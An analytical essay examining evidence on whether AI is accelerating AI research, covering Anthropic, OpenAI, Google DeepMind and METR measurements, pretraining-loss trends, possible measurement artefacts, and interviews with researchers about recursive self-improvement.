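This estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. "Leading" is a matter of degree, since a person may pick the question while Claude picks the method, so the share depends on the threshold the models use. A model may also rate work by a similar system too favorably. These problems don't seem to explain the whole rise from under 1% to 26%, but the exact figure deserves little weight.

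Even an accurate share can have two quite different causes. A team with 100 projects might hand 26 of them to Claude and use the time it saves to get through its work faster. If all the work is of equal size and Claude's projects need no human time, the speed-up is 100/74, or about 1.35 times. Alternatively, the people might keep all 100 projects while Claude leads 35 extra ones that nobody had thought worth doing. Claude's share is then 35/135, which is also 26%, but the extra projects may contribute very little. (Neither calculation counts Claude's help with projects that people lead.)

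### Success at different tasks

OpenAI publishes more kinds of measurement. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour.

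That ratio counts copies and the hours they run. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the scientific output. The company also counts experiments per active experimenter, a rough measure of information throughput. That number reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not account for the whole increase.

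Success rates come closer to measuring quality, because they hold the size of the task roughly constant. A second report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), breaks these rates down, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. The length of a task is the time a person would need to complete it.

| Task | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
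|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied with the type of work: agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that heavy users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents, so some of the improvement may come from more computation per task rather than better thinking.

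For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and kept only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish. This leaves out the work that is hardest to check. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn which tasks suit agents.

More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before September needed a human to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the tokens that agents produced. Token counts are a poor measure of how much agents contribute to planning, because a decision that redirects a project for months may take one sentence. But OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue.

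### How volume can outrun progress

The gap between 79% on monitoring and 25% on writing serving code limits how much agents can speed up a whole project. If a project is half monitoring and half writing serving code, and people redo whatever the agents get wrong, people still do 21% of the first half and 75% of the second, or 48% of all the work. The project then goes at most about twice as fast. Perfect monitoring would raise that only to 2.7 times. Keeping monitoring at 79% and bringing serving code up to the same level would raise it to 4.8 times.

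Even when agents do good work, research progress also rises less than proportionally with labour. Suppose, generously, that an agent's workday is worth as much as a human's, so that OpenAI's research labour is 4.1 times what its people supply alone. If researchers get in each other's way (λ = 0.5), progress is only twice as fast. If the number of chips stays fixed and labour is a poor substitute for them (σ = 0.5, with equal weights), research effort is 1.6 times as high. Waiting also limits the gain, as in the research cycle where thinking a hundred times faster saved only about 60% of the time.

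An episode in August suggests that chips were indeed scarce at OpenAI. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within a week. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Researchers quickly used the freed chips for training and experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

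### Three companies' capability trends

A company can avoid the problem of counting work by measuring how quickly its models improve. Google DeepMind did this in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

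In an interview that The News International covered in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements can be true. If new ideas keep getting harder to find, as in the standard growth model, steady progress takes more and more research effort, and AI may have supplied the extra effort. Google's progress would then depend heavily on AI without accelerating. Alternatively, Google's models may have improved faster after the October report.

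Anthropic let METR, an outside organisation, examine its evidence. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report does include a graph of Anthropic's scores on a capability index, where the recent trend is steeper than the old one.

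dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew that graph in several ways on the forum LessWrong. METR had argued against a single jump with no change in the trend. dprkay finds that the data also fit a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before. A bigger model could cause the jump without any feedback from AI to AI research, so only the steeper trend afterwards would count as evidence for a loop.

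Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, doubts even that. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* compares the laboratories' rates of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. The simplest explanation may be that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

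This explanation is a serious alternative to a loop, though it is based on sparse data. It predicts that Anthropic's trend will stay straight from now on, whereas a strengthening loop would keep bending it upwards.

### What pretraining loss measures

In November 2026, OpenAI published a measure whose curve did bend sharply that year. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence that developers harness comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants laboratories to use success at prediction as a common measure. Of all the company measures, this one comes closest to treating the quality of AI as a single quantity.

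Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. The tester gives the model a text that was not in its training data, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, then averages these values over the whole text. A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean that the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1.

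overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values, which come from tests on OpenAI's own code. The right-hand column below converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
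| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The step from 40% to 47% compounds with each token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the later model gives the correct text a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 does. Researchers can't tell from either number which abilities will appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

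Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's loss data on 13 models for METR. Two straight lines fit the data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and about 0.156 per year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that this ratio ranges from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

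Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier rate but, if the new rate lasts, between five and six months.

### What could have caused the break

AI help with research is one possible cause of the break, but the timing suggests that something else started it. OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and agents' total running time didn't exceed human working time until June. A model that appeared in February or March must have finished most of its development before then. Agents could still have contributed to the models that followed.

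gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a duller explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company would then have applied a backlog of human work, and afterwards trained larger models with computing power that it had been unable to use well before. gw presents this as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim that it is certainly true. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

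Part of the break could also be due to the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a text of 100 tokens. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 95 longer tokens and the model predicts the whole text equally well, its loss rises to 0.947 per token. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate, so the line before 2026 would look too flat and the break too sharp.

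Mowshowitz also reports that Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI concedes that it has little test data. Ord's more specific criticism is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection for the base models behind 19 openly available reasoning models. The results on the three collections were closely correlated. This makes Ord's criticism less worrying in general, but OpenAI may have changed its training data more than the developers of those models did.

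### Loss and ability come apart

If loss fully measured a model's quality, a sevenfold acceleration should show up in what models can do. According to Techkoll, METR researchers found no matching acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in METR's own capability index. Between 2023 and 2025, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed while the models became far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3, which have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI estimates that leading models gain 16.6 points a year, so that gap equals about 16 months of progress.

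Reinforcement learning produced much of the gap. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss describes the raw model before reinforcement learning, so it can't reflect what that stage adds. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in the same article. According to Techkoll, METR reads the curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their numbers aren't comparable.

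Ivanov estimated how much progress happens outside pretraining. Among the 19 open models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Measuring only loss would therefore have missed about half of their progress. Ivanov warns that the leading companies' models may not follow the same pattern.

METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model can be very good at predicting the next token and still make poor use of a long chain of reasoning, or the reverse. Capability tests let a model write at length, so scores depend on both skills, whereas loss measures only prediction. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison of GPT-4o with o3. If it is right, quality has at least two parts, which developers have improved at different times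 and by different methods.

### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people before most of these figures existed. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and the risks and possible regulations.

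Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would come, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers' views deserve to be taken seriously because they have seen unreleased systems, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join such a company. Nearly all the participants favoured more transparency, but they split over whether governments should set "red lines" for AI development.

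Twenty participants gave a clear view on whether companies would release systems that can speed up AI research. Half expected companies to keep them for internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on governments. Claude sorted the transcripts for this count. Ten participants mentioned limited computing power as a reason for keeping the systems internal, because chips that serve customers can't run research at the same time. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries.

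The interviewers gave everyone the same definition of an intelligence explosion, in which each AI system develops a more advanced one "faster and better than the last time". Someone who expected each system to take less time to develop and someone who expected each system to think much better than the one that built it could both accept this definition. So the participants' agreement that a loop is possible doesn't show which kind of improvement they had in mind.
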